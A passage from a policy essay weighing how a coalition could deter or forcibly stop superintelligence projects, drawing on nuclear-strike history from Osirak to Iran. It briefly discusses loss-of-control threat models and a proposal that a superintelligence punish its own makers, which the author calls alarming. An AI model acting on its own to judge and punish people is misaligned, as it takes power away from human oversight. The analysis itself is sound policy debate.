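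The more a project's leaders expect to gain from building superintelligence, the more certain they must be of a strike before the threat deters them. Suppose they expect to gain G if they finish the project, and to lose a data centre worth C if the coalition destroys it first. Let p be their estimate of the chance of a strike. The project looks worthwhile to them if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × C, so the threat deters them only if p is greater than G ÷ (G + C). If G equals C, p has to be above 50 per cent. If they think superintelligence is worth a hundred times as much as the data centre, p has to be above 99 per cent.

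The threat of losing a data centre will hardly deter leaders who expect to rule the world with what it produces, unless they think a strike is almost certain. The coalition can add other penalties, or persuade these leaders that the technology would be a disaster for them. This is a strong argument for putting shared interest first, as Soares does.

A vague threat makes a strike seem less likely and lets a builder test the coalition a little at a time. In July 1990, when Iraq was massing troops near Kuwait, the American ambassador told Saddam Hussein that her government had no opinion on his border dispute with the Kuwaitis. He invaded eight days later. Historians disagree about whether a firmer warning would have stopped him. The Security Council later gave him a clear deadline to leave and he ignored it, so clarity is not always enough. But a clear threat removes one cause of war, a leader's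 mistake about what others will tolerate. For the same reason, Soares wants states to say plainly how much they fear superintelligence.

The promise to leave an obedient state alone has to be believable too. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that the United States has badly damaged its own promises of this kind:

- Iraq dismantled its banned weapons after the 1991 war, but the sanctions continued and the United States invaded in 2003.
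- North Korea froze its plutonium programme for eight years under a 1994 agreement, while the United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits. North Korea then began a secret uranium programme, and the United States abandoned the deal.
- Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later a NATO air campaign helped to overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi.
- Iran was keeping to its 2015 nuclear agreement when the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored sanctions.

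American officials had reasons for each of these decisions, some unrelated to nuclear weapons. But a government deciding whether to shut down a data centre would notice that states that gave something up often suffered anyway. Miller recommends prompt sanctions relief and more agreement between Congress and the president, so that the next administration is less likely to undo a deal. He also suggests putting weapons ahead of other disputes. A coalition against superintelligence would have to do the same, even if the builder's government behaved badly in other ways.

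A threat of force is hardest to believe when the target has nuclear weapons. Bateman asked what would happen if the builder were North Korea, India or Pakistan. A nuclear-armed government can respond to an air raid by destroying a city, and both sides know this. Its leaders may reasonably conclude that nobody would take that risk over some computers. Soares answered that states should treat superintelligence as at least as serious a danger as nuclear war, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Bateman took this to mean that a strike might stay limited if everyone understood that the attackers wanted only to stop the project, not to overthrow the regime.

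Governments will find it hard to convince anyone that a technology is dangerous enough to justify force unless they act as though they believe it. If the United States warned that it would risk nuclear war to prevent superintelligence while still training its own frontier systems, other countries would suspect a bluff, or a plan to build superintelligence first. Stopping its own projects and admitting inspectors would be persuasive because both would be real sacrifices. Punishing allies as well as enemies would help for the same reason. The Carnegie Endowment criticised the Bush administration for concentrating on three "evil" states, since this risked overlooking grave dangers elsewhere, such as in Pakistan.

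A coalition that makes its threat more believable by staking its reputation on destroying every forbidden data centre may feel obliged to bomb one that turns out to be harmless, for fear that nobody will believe it next time. It would be safer to promise some penalty for every violation and reserve the threat of force for dangerous projects whose operators refuse to stop.

### Deterrence without a treaty

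In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, their scheme of threatened sabotage, could deter states that had not agreed on any rules. Rivals would have reason to disable a superintelligence project because the state building it might lose control of it, endangering everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the AI version already exists, because data centres are large, visible and easy to damage. Burying one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building it normally and push the cost to several hundred billion dollars. They say the standoff needs no long treaty negotiations, only that states recognise the position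 they are in. They give an example of how attacks might escalate:

| Step | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spy on developers' messages, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steal a model, secretly degrade its training, or make chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Delete code, or launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or their power plants |
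| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres, or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

This scheme is attractive because it relies on self-interest. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary moratorium would be "toothless", because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of cheating.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney is less sure that the standoff would work. He assumes the United States is in the lead and breaks the forecast into three steps. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the Americans alone had superintelligence. If China expected this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would attack American projects hard enough to delay them by six months. If it attacked, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States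 would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The figures are guesses, but they show how several fairly likely steps can combine into an unlikely result.

Much of his doubt is about whether a Chinese threat would be credible. The United States might think China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. China might be afraid to strike a nuclear-armed rival, or might see no need to attack because it expected to catch up quickly, perhaps by stealing American models. There is also no obvious moment to act, because American companies could enlarge their training runs a little at a time, so that no single increase seemed worth a war.

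Delaney also replies to these objections. China could start with small cyberattacks, which would show where its limits were and leave time to negotiate. Ambiguity can deter as well. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is more careful than it would be if NATO never fired.

The comparison with drones is only partly reassuring. If a drone goes too far, NATO can shoot down the next one, but a rival that misjudged a superintelligence project might not get another chance. An agreed limit on computing power would give both sides a definite, if somewhat arbitrary, line, and a builder would know how to avoid attack. Without a rule, a nervous neighbour might still sabotage a state that slowed down, so the state would have less reason to slow down.

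The scheme requires much agreement between states. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear to one another how they would escalate, accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and formally agree not to fortify their data centres. They compare this last agreement to the 1972 treaty that limited defences against nuclear missiles. With all this in place, their proposal would differ from a treaty mainly in that each state would decide for itself when to attack.

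Delaney notes that someone who wanted the standoff to work might advise companies not to adopt the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see their work and disable it without bombs. But if Chinese spies can easily get into a laboratory, criminals may be able to as well, and Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Inspectors would be a better way to let a rival see what a laboratory is doing.

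### Would states that understood the danger need enforcement?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that enforcement would seldom be necessary. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and want to survive. The paper accepts these assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that racing would be self-defeating. A rival might start a war to stop the project. The builder might lose control of a system stronger than its own army. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own democracy.

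They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it believes the other will too. Their illustration uses these payoffs, where a higher number is better for the state making the choice:

| | The other state holds back | The other state builds |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state builds | 2 | 1 |

Let q be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 10q on average, and building is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better whenever q is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. On these numbers, inspectors could be far from perfect. Katzke and Futerman also think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, at least while it needs enormous data centres. They quote Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes on rogue data centres and answer that, once leaders understood the danger, the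 prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

The conclusion depends on the table's payoff of 2 for a state that builds alone. A leader who trusted his own engineers and expected to rule the world might put that payoff at 12. He would then do better by building no matter what the other state did, which makes the game the better-known prisoner's dilemma. Only a penalty would change his mind, because he would build even if perfect inspections showed that the other state was not building.

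Another of their examples shows how confidence in one's own system makes trust harder. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance that their own system would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they count either outcome as a total disaster, building is the safer choice. Inspectors could change that by convincing them that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 per cent. But if the Americans put the risk from their own system at only 1 per cent, they would need to be more than 99 per cent sure that China wouldn't build one.

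So Katzke and Futerman are probably right about governments that share their view of the danger, and for those governments a treaty would mostly provide reassurance. Enforcement is meant for the other governments, which may be few, but one could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each of ten capable states had a 95 per cent chance of holding back, and each decided independently, the chance that all ten would hold back would be only about 60 per cent. Katzke and Futerman's own phrase also implies that even the cautious states would keep the possibility of war in mind.

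### Taking away the prize

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, tries to change the mind of the leader who expects to win. He proposes that governments and companies publicly agree that anyone who breaks a widely accepted rule on AI should lose more than they gained. The agreement would add this penalty to whatever rules people had already accepted, without defining the rules itself.

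The principle is sound, but the penalty has to be fairly harsh to work. If a violator has a 50 per cent chance of escaping punishment, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter it. If the chance is 90 per cent, the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain. No human court could collect that from someone who controlled a superintelligence, so Manheim makes the unusual proposal that the superintelligence collect it. If people discussed the agreement widely enough, the system would probably learn about it from its training data. A system with roughly human values would understand that its makers had cheated, and might refuse to reward them or might even punish them. Its makers would have been foolish to build a system without such values, and in either case they could not count on benefiting from it.

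Manheim admits that a system might be loyal to its makers and ignore their broken promises. He thinks they would be unwise to trust such a system, but an ambitious leader would probably try to build one anyway. Encouraging a superintelligence to decide who deserves punishment is also alarming, especially if it might punish a whole country for what a few officials did. Manheim's claim that his proposal would shift incentives "at least marginally" seems fair. It might make a hesitant builder worry a little more, but it wouldn't protect anyone else if the builder went ahead, because the penalty would come only after the superintelligence existed.

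## Has force stopped dangerous programmes before?

A coalition that failed to deter a builder would have to stop the project by force. The best evidence on whether that would work is what happened to the nuclear programmes that foreign governments have attacked since 1942, because no government has yet bombed a data centre to prevent superintelligence.

A state can get the material for a nuclear bomb by making plutonium in a reactor or by enriching uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that splits most easily from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent. Reactors are large and hard to hide, but centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, fit into ordinary buildings and tunnels.

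### Osirak

In 1981, eight Israeli jets destroyed the main reactor at Iraq's Osirak site in less than two minutes. Iraq still had no nuclear weapons when it fought the Gulf War ten years later, and many American officials credited the raid. The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005) that they were wrong, because Iraq would have struggled to produce a bomb with that reactor anyway.

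Estimates of how much plutonium it could have made varied a great deal. Even the most advanced bomb designs need about 5 kilograms.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | About 8 months |
| France, which supplied the reactor | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

Iraq would also have had to hide the work. According to Reiter, making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, with French technicians on the site every day. The reactor would have burned extra fuel, and France could have cut off the supply. Critics of the inspections replied that Iraq could have invented reasons to keep inspectors out or blacked out the cameras, but it could not have run the reactor without the foreign technicians.

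After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had been in prison since 1979, and told him to build a bomb in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter their factories and mask the heat they gave off. On Jafar's advice, Iraq stayed in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while work on the bomb continued elsewhere.

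Historians disagree about whether Israel interrupted a weapons programme. Reiter thinks Iraq already wanted the reactor for a weapon, and cites a 1975 speech in which Saddam called it the first step towards an Arab atomic bomb. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on newer Iraqi sources and concluded that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme "that did not previously exist". She also found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower, more difficult technical route. The American investigators who searched Iraq after 2003 similarly wrote that losing the reactor pushed Iraq into clandestine enrichment, in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005).

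Defenders of the raid can point out that enrichment was a slower route to a bomb. Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter answers, argued that it proved so hard that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Reiter's confidence in inspections is also open to doubt, since inspectors later missed secret enrichment research at Tuwaitha, the complex where Osirak stood. But Iraq was getting close, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. The delay mattered only because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. If he had waited five years, he might have had a nuclear weapon in that war, from a programme the raid had helped to create.

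### How inspectors disarmed Iraq

American pilots bombed Iraq's nuclear sites heavily in 1991. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that many of the bombs missed, and that some plants escaped attack because US officials didn't know where they were or that they existed. The planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the war began, but inspectors later found more than twenty.

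Those inspectors came because the ceasefire required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear sites, led the nuclear inspections, and a special UN commission handled the rest. Iraq obstructed both. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots near inspectors who were filming trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. In September they held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it had found papers about the bomb programme. Iraq gave way under pressure from the Security Council and American threats of force.

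Inspections achieved much more than the bombing had. In 1992 inspectors demolished Al Atheer, Iraq's main centre for designing a nuclear bomb, which had survived the air war largely intact. By early 1994 they had shipped all of Iraq's known bomb-grade uranium out of the country. The UN commission oversaw the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, and in 1996 it destroyed Al Hakam, a biological weapons factory that the pilots had never known about.

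Limited bombing during those years had mixed effects. In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at a plant at Zaafaraniyah to punish Iraq for defying the inspectors, and Fuhrmann thinks this significantly set back one of Iraq's enrichment methods. In December 1998 the Americans and British bombed Iraq for four days to weaken its banned weapons programmes, but only one of the targets seems to have been related to nuclear weapons. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let them back for almost four years. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The inspectors had succeeded, but with no one inside Iraq to confirm it, governments could go on believing otherwise.

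Iraq after 1991 is the best example of force helping to end a weapons programme, which it did by getting inspectors into the country. It would be hard to repeat, because Iraq had just lost a war and could not freely sell its oil, and the five permanent members of the Security Council agreed for several years on what Iraq had to do.

### Syria

In September 2007 Israeli jets destroyed a building at al Kibar, in the Syrian desert. Fuhrmann describes it as a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet switched on. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and no evidence has emerged that it tried to build another.

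Supporters of preventive strikes have good reason to like this case. Syria had one important plant and depended on a foreign supplier, so it had little to rebuild with. Israel did not officially admit the raid until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. The Islamic State later captured that part of the country, and fortunately there was no reactor there. But the civil war that broke out in 2011 would probably have stopped a Syrian nuclear programme anyway, so we can clearly credit the raid only with stopping the programme for about four years.

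In a 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests why the outcomes differed. A state that has barely begun may decide after an attack that a bomb isn't worth pursuing. A state halfway there might give up or press on. A state that can already make its own bomb material can rebuild quickly, has powerful people with a stake in the programme, and has a new reason to want a deterrent. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to show much more than that. Still, she used it to warn that bombing Iran might bring an Iranian bomb closer.

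### Sixteen attacks

In *Attacking the Atom*, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann (2011) studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, comparing peacetime strikes with wartime raids. The peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. The wartime raids were less effective, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. In 1980, for example, Iranian jets on their way home from another mission bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and did only minor damage.

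Sixteen attacks is a small sample, and they were not independent, because several hit the same few places, such as a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway and an unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr. Attackers also choose their targets, and if they mostly bomb programmes that look easy to destroy, the average result will be better than a coalition should expect against a difficult one.

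The study found that the attacks that worked came well before the danger was imminent. The moral case for an attack and its support in international law are both weakest at that stage, but a coalition that waits until everyone can see the danger may be too late for a strike to work.

In an earlier study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a government bombed, or seriously considered bombing, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. An attack, or a plan for one, was more likely if the two states had fought before, if the target was a harsh autocracy, or if their foreign policies were far apart. Fear of retaliation or of international condemnation made no clear difference overall. In 2020 other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the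 same figure for past conflict, which confirms the calculation but not the explanation.

Condemnation has still mattered in some cases. Fuhrmann quotes Indian officials who gave it as a reason for not bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s. Before Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor, it asked President Bush to do so, and he refused partly because he expected an outcry.

States have attacked the programmes of their enemies, whether or not those enemies were breaking a rule, so a coalition that enforced a rule equally on friends and rivals would have no precedent. Israel bombed Iraq, which it had fought twice, but not Algeria, which also had poor relations with Israel and may have wanted a bomb. Every attack on a state without nuclear weapons hit an undemocratic government, while Britain, France and India built their bombs without being attacked.

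Governments have also considered many attacks and decided against them. The United States thought about bombing China's programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, and India came close to bombing Pakistan's. All three targets now have nuclear weapons, and none has used them in war. Restraint let the bomb spread, but it may have prevented several wars. If MIRI is right that building superintelligence would kill everyone, restraint could not turn out so well.

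### Iran

Iran is the largest test so far, and the results are not yet fully known. Israel attacked its nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Arms Control Association, 2025) reports that Iranian officials said their country had stopped enriching uranium because of the damage.

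When the attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Uranium at that level has already undergone most of the enrichment work needed to reach bomb grade. With further enrichment, this stock would be enough for ten weapons by the agency's yardstick, and both the agency and Western governments believe that most of it survived (Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, 2026). The agency aims to detect within a month if a state diverts enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, but it has been unable to locate or check Iran's for about seventeen months.

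There may also be a fourth enrichment plant. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new one at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any uranium, and said it was "increasingly concerned". A small hidden plant would matter a lot, because turning 60 per cent uranium into bomb material takes far fewer centrifuges than starting from natural uranium.

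Inspections recovered a little after the first attacks and then collapsed after the second:

| Period | What inspectors could visit |
|---|---|
| June to August 2025 | Nothing at first, then the Bushehr power station |
| Autumn 2025 to February 2026 | Almost all the undamaged sites, but none of the bombed ones |
| March to early June 2026 | Bushehr only |
| Summer 2026 | Nothing |
| Autumn 2026 | Bushehr only |

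The timing of the second campaign made this worse. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, records that American and Iranian negotiators had met the day before and that technical talks would follow in Vienna the next week. The war began on 28 February. Satellite pictures show fairly little new damage at the main nuclear sites. They show damage to the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a factory for heavy water, which some reactors use. The agency's June reports "showed very little change" from those before the war, according to The Korea Times (2026). But the war ended the inspectors' access to nearly all the sites that the 2025 bombing had spared.

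Iran says it cannot allow normal inspections while it is under attack, a position repeated by Iranian state television in *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (Press TV, 2026). The IAEA replies that Iran's duties under the NPT do not depend on whether it feels threatened. The IAEA is right about the treaty, but Iran's fear is understandable, since an attacker could use an inspector's report on the uranium's location to choose targets.

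Iran's leaders have not announced that they want a bomb, and Iran has not left the NPT, but calling for withdrawal has become respectable there. In November its parliament debated both withdrawal and a change in nuclear doctrine (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026), and a senior member called withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026). In September the Egyptian news site Veto (2026) quoted another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, as saying that higher officials had ruled out withdrawal. He himself thought Iran should leave once it had a nuclear weapon.

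### Do strikes push states towards the bomb?

After the June 2025 attacks, many experts expected lasting harm to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Horschig (2025), in *What the Iran Strikes Mean for Nuclear Diplomacy*, argued that the harm was smaller than they feared, and that the strikes might even have helped. Russia, China and several other governments condemned the strikes, but Britain and Australia backed them, and few states said the strikes endangered the NPT. Horschig thought this was because the American operation lasted only 18 hours and targeted only nuclear sites, and because the United States had long opposed the spread of the bomb. A ceasefire followed within two days. Other countries tempted to build a bomb had also seen the possible consequences.

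Others argued the opposite as soon as Israel began bombing Iran. Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argued that bombs cannot destroy what scientists know, that inspectors would lose access, and that Iranians who already wanted a nuclear bomb would become more persuasive. Chatham House's *Israel’s strikes might accelerate Iran’s race towards nuclear weapons* (2025) added that the attacks had exposed the weakness of Iran's conventional defences, so a crude nuclear bomb might look like the only reliable protection. It also noted that a rush to build one would be hard to hide and would probably bring more attacks.

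According to Dawn's *What the attack on Iran’s nuclear sites means for the non-proliferation regime* (2026), states accept inspections partly because they expect to be safer as a result, but they have now seen two nuclear-armed states bomb inspected sites while North Korea, which left the NPT and built a bomb, has been left alone. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement the day before Israel attacked, so this is not a clear case of a state being punished for following the rules. Still, the bombing may influence other governments' decisions about admitting inspectors more than the board's finding does.

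So far the critics have been right about inspections. Whether they are right about the bomb is unknown, mainly because inspections were lost. Later events have badly weakened Horschig's argument, which depended on a short, narrow strike that ended the fighting. Eight months later the same two countries began a much wider war, which Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described as still going on in October. Horschig had warned that her verdict would change if Iran left the NPT or moved decisively towards a weapon. A coalition that wants the benefits she described would have to stop after the first strike and convince everyone that it had stopped.

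### From reactors to data centres

A large data centre is more like a reactor than like a hall of centrifuges. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that data centres and their power supplies are visible, and that an agreement could require operators to hand over records of how they had used their chips. The chips are also hard to replace because so few companies can make them. A small country that lost its only large cluster while under an export ban would be in roughly Syria's position and might well give up.

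After the strike on Osirak, Iraq spread its nuclear work over many sites and changed its method. An AI developer might respond similarly by dividing its chips among several smaller buildings or renting computing power abroad under a false name. Daley points out that a real monitoring system would need help from every country that hosts the relevant chips and cloud services.

The bigger difference is that a trained AI model is easier to save from a strike than uranium. Iran's plants were enormous, but the uranium they produced was small enough to move by truck and probably outlasted them. A model fits on a few hard drives and can be copied to many places, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. To stop a model, a strike on a data centre therefore has to come before the training is finished.

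Knowledge also spreads faster in AI. Iraq's scientists needed years to learn enrichment, while AI researchers publish many of their methods and take the rest with them when they change jobs. If the number of chips needed for a given result halved every year as methods improved, a strike that destroyed three quarters of a builder's chips would delay it by two years, even if it never bought another chip. Destroying fifteen sixteenths would delay it by four. The same improvements would let other groups afford the project for the first time.

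The value of a two-year delay depends on what people do with it. Delays to nuclear weapons have mattered because governments change, lose wars or make deals, and because one more nuclear power has not so far meant disaster. If superintelligence would kill everyone, a two-year delay might matter far more than any delay to Iraq's bomb, but it would matter very little if rival developers carried on. The builder might also react as Saddam did, by replacing a project that outsiders could watch with a larger, secret one.

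For AI, the most encouraging precedent is the disarming of Iraq after 1991. Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips, read the records and switch the machines off, and they can keep doing so for years. It would be harder than in Iraq to be sure they had removed everything, because they could never prove that nobody had kept a copy of the software. But they could find the chips needed to train a successor, while a pilot could not if the chips were well hidden.

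All this evidence comes from attacks on countries that could not hit back with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered bombing China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but decided against it. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and missed. No attack has ended the weapons programme of a nuclear-armed state, so there is no precedent for destroying a project in the United States or China.

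## Could the power to enforce become the greater danger?

A coalition would probably not dare to bomb a data centre in the United States or China, but it could bomb one almost anywhere else. People could reasonably fear that power even if the coalition had always used it well, because later leaders would inherit it and might want it for other purposes.

### A tyranny without neighbours

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why totalitarian governments have not lasted. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China loosened their grip after Stalin and Mao died, when new leaders believed less in the cause and could see that freer countries were richer. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign army to defeat it and no free neighbours to make its failures obvious. Its rulers would still die, but Caplan thought technology might make succession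 less of a threat to the regime, for example through medicine that kept one ruler alive far longer.

When Caplan previewed the argument on the website Econlib (2005), one reader pointed out that ancient Egypt's rulers had lasted for thousands of years with little outside pressure. The reader asked who, under a world government, would know of anything better.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand more. If the number of independent countries doesn't fall, his estimate drops to 0.1 per cent. If the number falls to one, his estimate rises to 25 per cent. He admits that these figures involve a lot of guesswork.

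Bostrom wants much stronger global governance but accepts that it could go badly wrong. He concludes, in a passage quoted in *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, that his argument gives a "pro tanto" reason for more surveillance and policing, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He warns that a system ready for "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way, and suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before anyone can use it. But he also thinks that people who value their country's sovereignty could reasonably prefer a world government to something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues instead that empowering a global government would probably increase the risk of an existential catastrophe.

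The proposal needs a body much smaller than a world government. Its inspectors would count chips and its members might destroy data centres, but it would not tax anyone or run the police, and the world would still have nearly 200 states. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, also argues that a lasting global tyranny would be very hard to establish. The regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside rivals, resistance at home and social change, and no totalitarian state has come close to doing that.

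Even a small chance of such a regime matters, though. Suppose a treaty created a one-in-ten chance that the world would end up under a single government. By Caplan's figures, that would add about 2.5 percentage points to the risk of a lasting tyranny. Assuming such a tyranny would be about as bad as extinction, the treaty would still be worth having if it cut the risk of extinction by 10 points, but not if that risk was only 1 per cent to begin with, as one of Yudkowsky's critics thought.

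Superintelligence could itself make tyranny easier. A ruler who controlled a superintelligent AI would need few loyal soldiers or officials, and might be able to live indefinitely. Anyone who fears a permanent dictatorship therefore has reason both to want the ban and to distrust the people enforcing it.

### How a narrow power grows

A ban on large training runs might not stay narrow, because developers keep finding ways to train the same system with fewer chips. If the number of chips needed halved every year, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about ten in a decade. Inspectors who now need to watch a few hundred large buildings would then have to watch ordinary offices, which is much closer to the surveillance Bostrom imagined. MIRI's draft restricts research into better training methods to slow this down. That would keep the inspections smaller for longer, but it would also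 mean policing what scientists may study and publish.

Expiry dates would help limit the power to enforce. The law Congress passed to authorise force after the attacks of September 2001 had no end date, and presidents relied on it for more than twenty years, including against groups that did not exist when it was passed. The Security Council's sanctions on Iraq also had no end date, so a single permanent member could keep them in place by vetoing a resolution to lift them.

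Permission to use force should lapse every few years unless a large majority renews it. The ban on building should be harder to end, or companies would start preparing for the day it expired. A treaty could also require a fresh vote before inspectors extended their searches to smaller computers. The technical pressure to search them would remain, but governments would have to decide openly whether the danger still justified the intrusion.

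If the United States and China shared control, each would have some protection from the other. Brazil or Kenya would have less, because the two powers might agree to bully a third country. That is another reason to give smaller members votes and access to the evidence.

### Saving humanity or beating China

A government can turn a sincere worry about humanity into a plan for its own advantage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how leading officials became concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI) after the release of ChatGPT. Many people in Washington came to believe that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it first lasting dominance. Bostrom had popularised that last idea in a 2014 book about the dangers of superintelligence. In Washington, it became a reason to do everything possible to stop China from building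 AGI first. In July 2026, Trump told reporters that America's goal must be "to dominate the future". In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Greminger (2026) finds this remark concerning given the extreme risks.

The CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, became the best-known example of planning for force in this race. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote it. Many readers learned of his ideas through headlines such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), but his formal recommendations include the exercise on when and how to intervene and the talks with China, not bombing.

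*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Stokes writes that a state behind in the race could sabotage the leading state's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". A French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes his warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

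At an online event on 3 September, reported by the *South China Morning Post* the next day, Stokes also said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. That could be a useful safeguard, since setting a standard of proof beforehand makes it harder to lower later. But it could also encourage officials to look for evidence to support an attack they already wanted.

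William Hartung, a Washington arms analyst quoted in the same coverage, called it extremely reckless to strike Chinese data centres because of how someone might use them in future. The Chinese news site Guancha objected that technology which did not yet exist was becoming a reason to hit civilian infrastructure. Huaqiao Wang acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy.

Stokes writes openly about the rivalry between the United States and China, and does not disguise a plan for American advantage as a plan to save humanity. He lists five ways AGI could affect the balance of power, including economic growth, influence over information, new weapons and loss of control. He also doubts that China's AI community is pursuing AGI as single-mindedly as Silicon Valley is. But a government that had used his exercise to choose targets and prepare its evidence could later present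 the same attack as enforcement of a treaty.

The best protection is to make the attacker follow the same rule it enforces. If the United States had stopped its own largest training runs and admitted foreign inspectors, destroying a Chinese project would not put it ahead in the race to AGI. A treaty could also rule out the theft that Stokes wants the government to prepare for, by requiring members to destroy any models they seize while inspectors from several countries watch. These rules would support MIRI's Article XII, which limits the aims of an attack but otherwise relies on what the attacker says its aims are.

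No treaty can guarantee that its enforcers have pure motives, but enforcement can do good without them. Britain gained influence from its campaign against the slave trade, and the campaign still benefited the people it freed. Even if a rule prevents an attacker from keeping the most obvious gains, a government may still notice a violation at a rival's data centre sooner than one at an ally's. Making every member subject to random inspections would reduce that bias, but the inspections would not reach states outside the treaty.

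### Wearing down the ban on force

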